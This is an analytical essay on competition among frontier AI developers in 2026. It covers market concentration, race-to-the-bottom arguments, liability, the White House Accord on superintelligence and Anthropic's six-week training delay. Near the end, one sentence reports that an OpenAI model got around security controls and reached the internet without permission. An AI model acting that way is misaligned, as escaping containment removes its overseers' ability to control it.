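Under American merger guidelines, a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so this market was highly concentrated in both 2023 and 2025. Including the remaining developers would raise the 2023 figure more than the 2025 one, so concentration may have fallen. But the top three's combined share rose from 69% to 88%, leaving much less of the market to other developers. Customers now have a more even choice among the three. These figures leave out consumers and predate Meta's and Microsoft's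 newest models.

Computing is also concentrated among very large suppliers. Amazon's cloud business had more than three times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as OpenAI had in all of 2025 (about $13 billion). More companies now have a leading model, but nearly all of them own a huge computing business or rent from one. On balance, competing for the best model has become easier for companies that are already rich but harder for others.

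### Who has more to lose

Many people who worry about AI safety think this rivalry makes developers careless. A company that spends an extra month testing a model bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. In the formal race model, developers also choose less safety when they have more competitors.

Anthropic has tried to use competition to spread safety practices, an approach Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes others race too. He adds that a lab could set a good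 example from second place.

Defenders of the large firms usually argue that these firms have more to lose than a start-up, and cite the losses of Alphabet's shareholders after the Bard advertisement. Mark Zuckerberg made a broader version of this argument in September 2026, when he rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown. He repeated the claim from his August letter that people won't use misaligned agents, and added that legal liability gives labs another reason to be careful (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He also said that Meta had delayed its agent, Muse, for months (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026).

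There is something to this, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose that releasing a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. A firm worth $3 trillion expects to lose at most

0.001 × $3 trillion = $3 billion,

and a lab worth $300 billion expects to lose at most $300 million. The large firm has reason to spend ten times as much on precautions as the lab, but still less than a third of what the risk would justify. Even that assumes courts could trace the harm to the company. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, points to Meta's own history, arguing that Zuckerberg spent the 2010s amplifying political extremism and addicting teenagers with little apparent thought for the consequences. Facebook had plenty to lose then as well.

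Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and wants governments to help developers coordinate. Coordination is awkward under competition law because an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. On 18 September four consumers sued four AI developers in San Francisco, alleging such an agreement. Meta and Microsoft, which had not publicly accepted the proposal to coordinate, were not defendants (Constantin, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, 2026). The same day Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft defended regulation on television and said the industry's new caution was responsible, not self-interested. Demis Hassabis of Google had been warmer about Amodei's plan, saying the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

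### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the results. The accord has no penalties, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

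Zuckerberg, who had refused to join the slowdown two weeks earlier, was the accord's main author. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the meeting and that Huang gathered support for it. The board committee was a small change for Meta, because Zuckerberg had already promised in August that independent directors would provide similar oversight.

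Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the pledge, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed to it. If companies with more to lose were more careful, these two should have been among the first to accept such an easy promise. This is weak evidence, however, because a careful company might refuse to sign something it thought too vague, and signing required very little of the others.

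The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the White House published deadlines for the six companies. By 31 December, each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have convened its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

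Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have any standards to audit. Each company also seems free to choose its own auditor and write its own standards. Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit, but the law and the accounting profession decide what counts as a pass. The first useful evidence will be whether any auditor reports a failure and whether the company then delays a model.

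### Anthropic delays a model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No auditor was involved in the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

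Six weeks can be expensive. If a model normally stays competitive for six months, and rivals release theirs on schedule, a model that comes out six weeks late loses

6 ÷ 26 ≈ 23%

of its best selling time. Anthropic was in a good position to bear that cost, with one of the leading models and $81 billion of new capital. Because it acted alone, it also avoided the antitrust problem of agreeing a slowdown with competitors.

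OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after one got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports the essay and the delay, but no response from Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. On what is known, the companies with the most to lose did not lead the slowdown, though they may have responded less publicly and could hardly have reorganised their training schedules in a few days.

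Two of the fastest competitors had chosen to slow down, which also weakens the racing argument. The argument holds up better if it claims only that companies that are behind take more risks. Anthropic was in a position to wait, while Meta had only just caught up and Microsoft was still trying to. A more cynical reading is that leaders prefer a slower race. Google doesn't fit either account neatly. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan in September, when Gemini was still behind, but Koray Kavukcuoglu was still talking about reaching AGI first on the day before Anthropic announced its delay.
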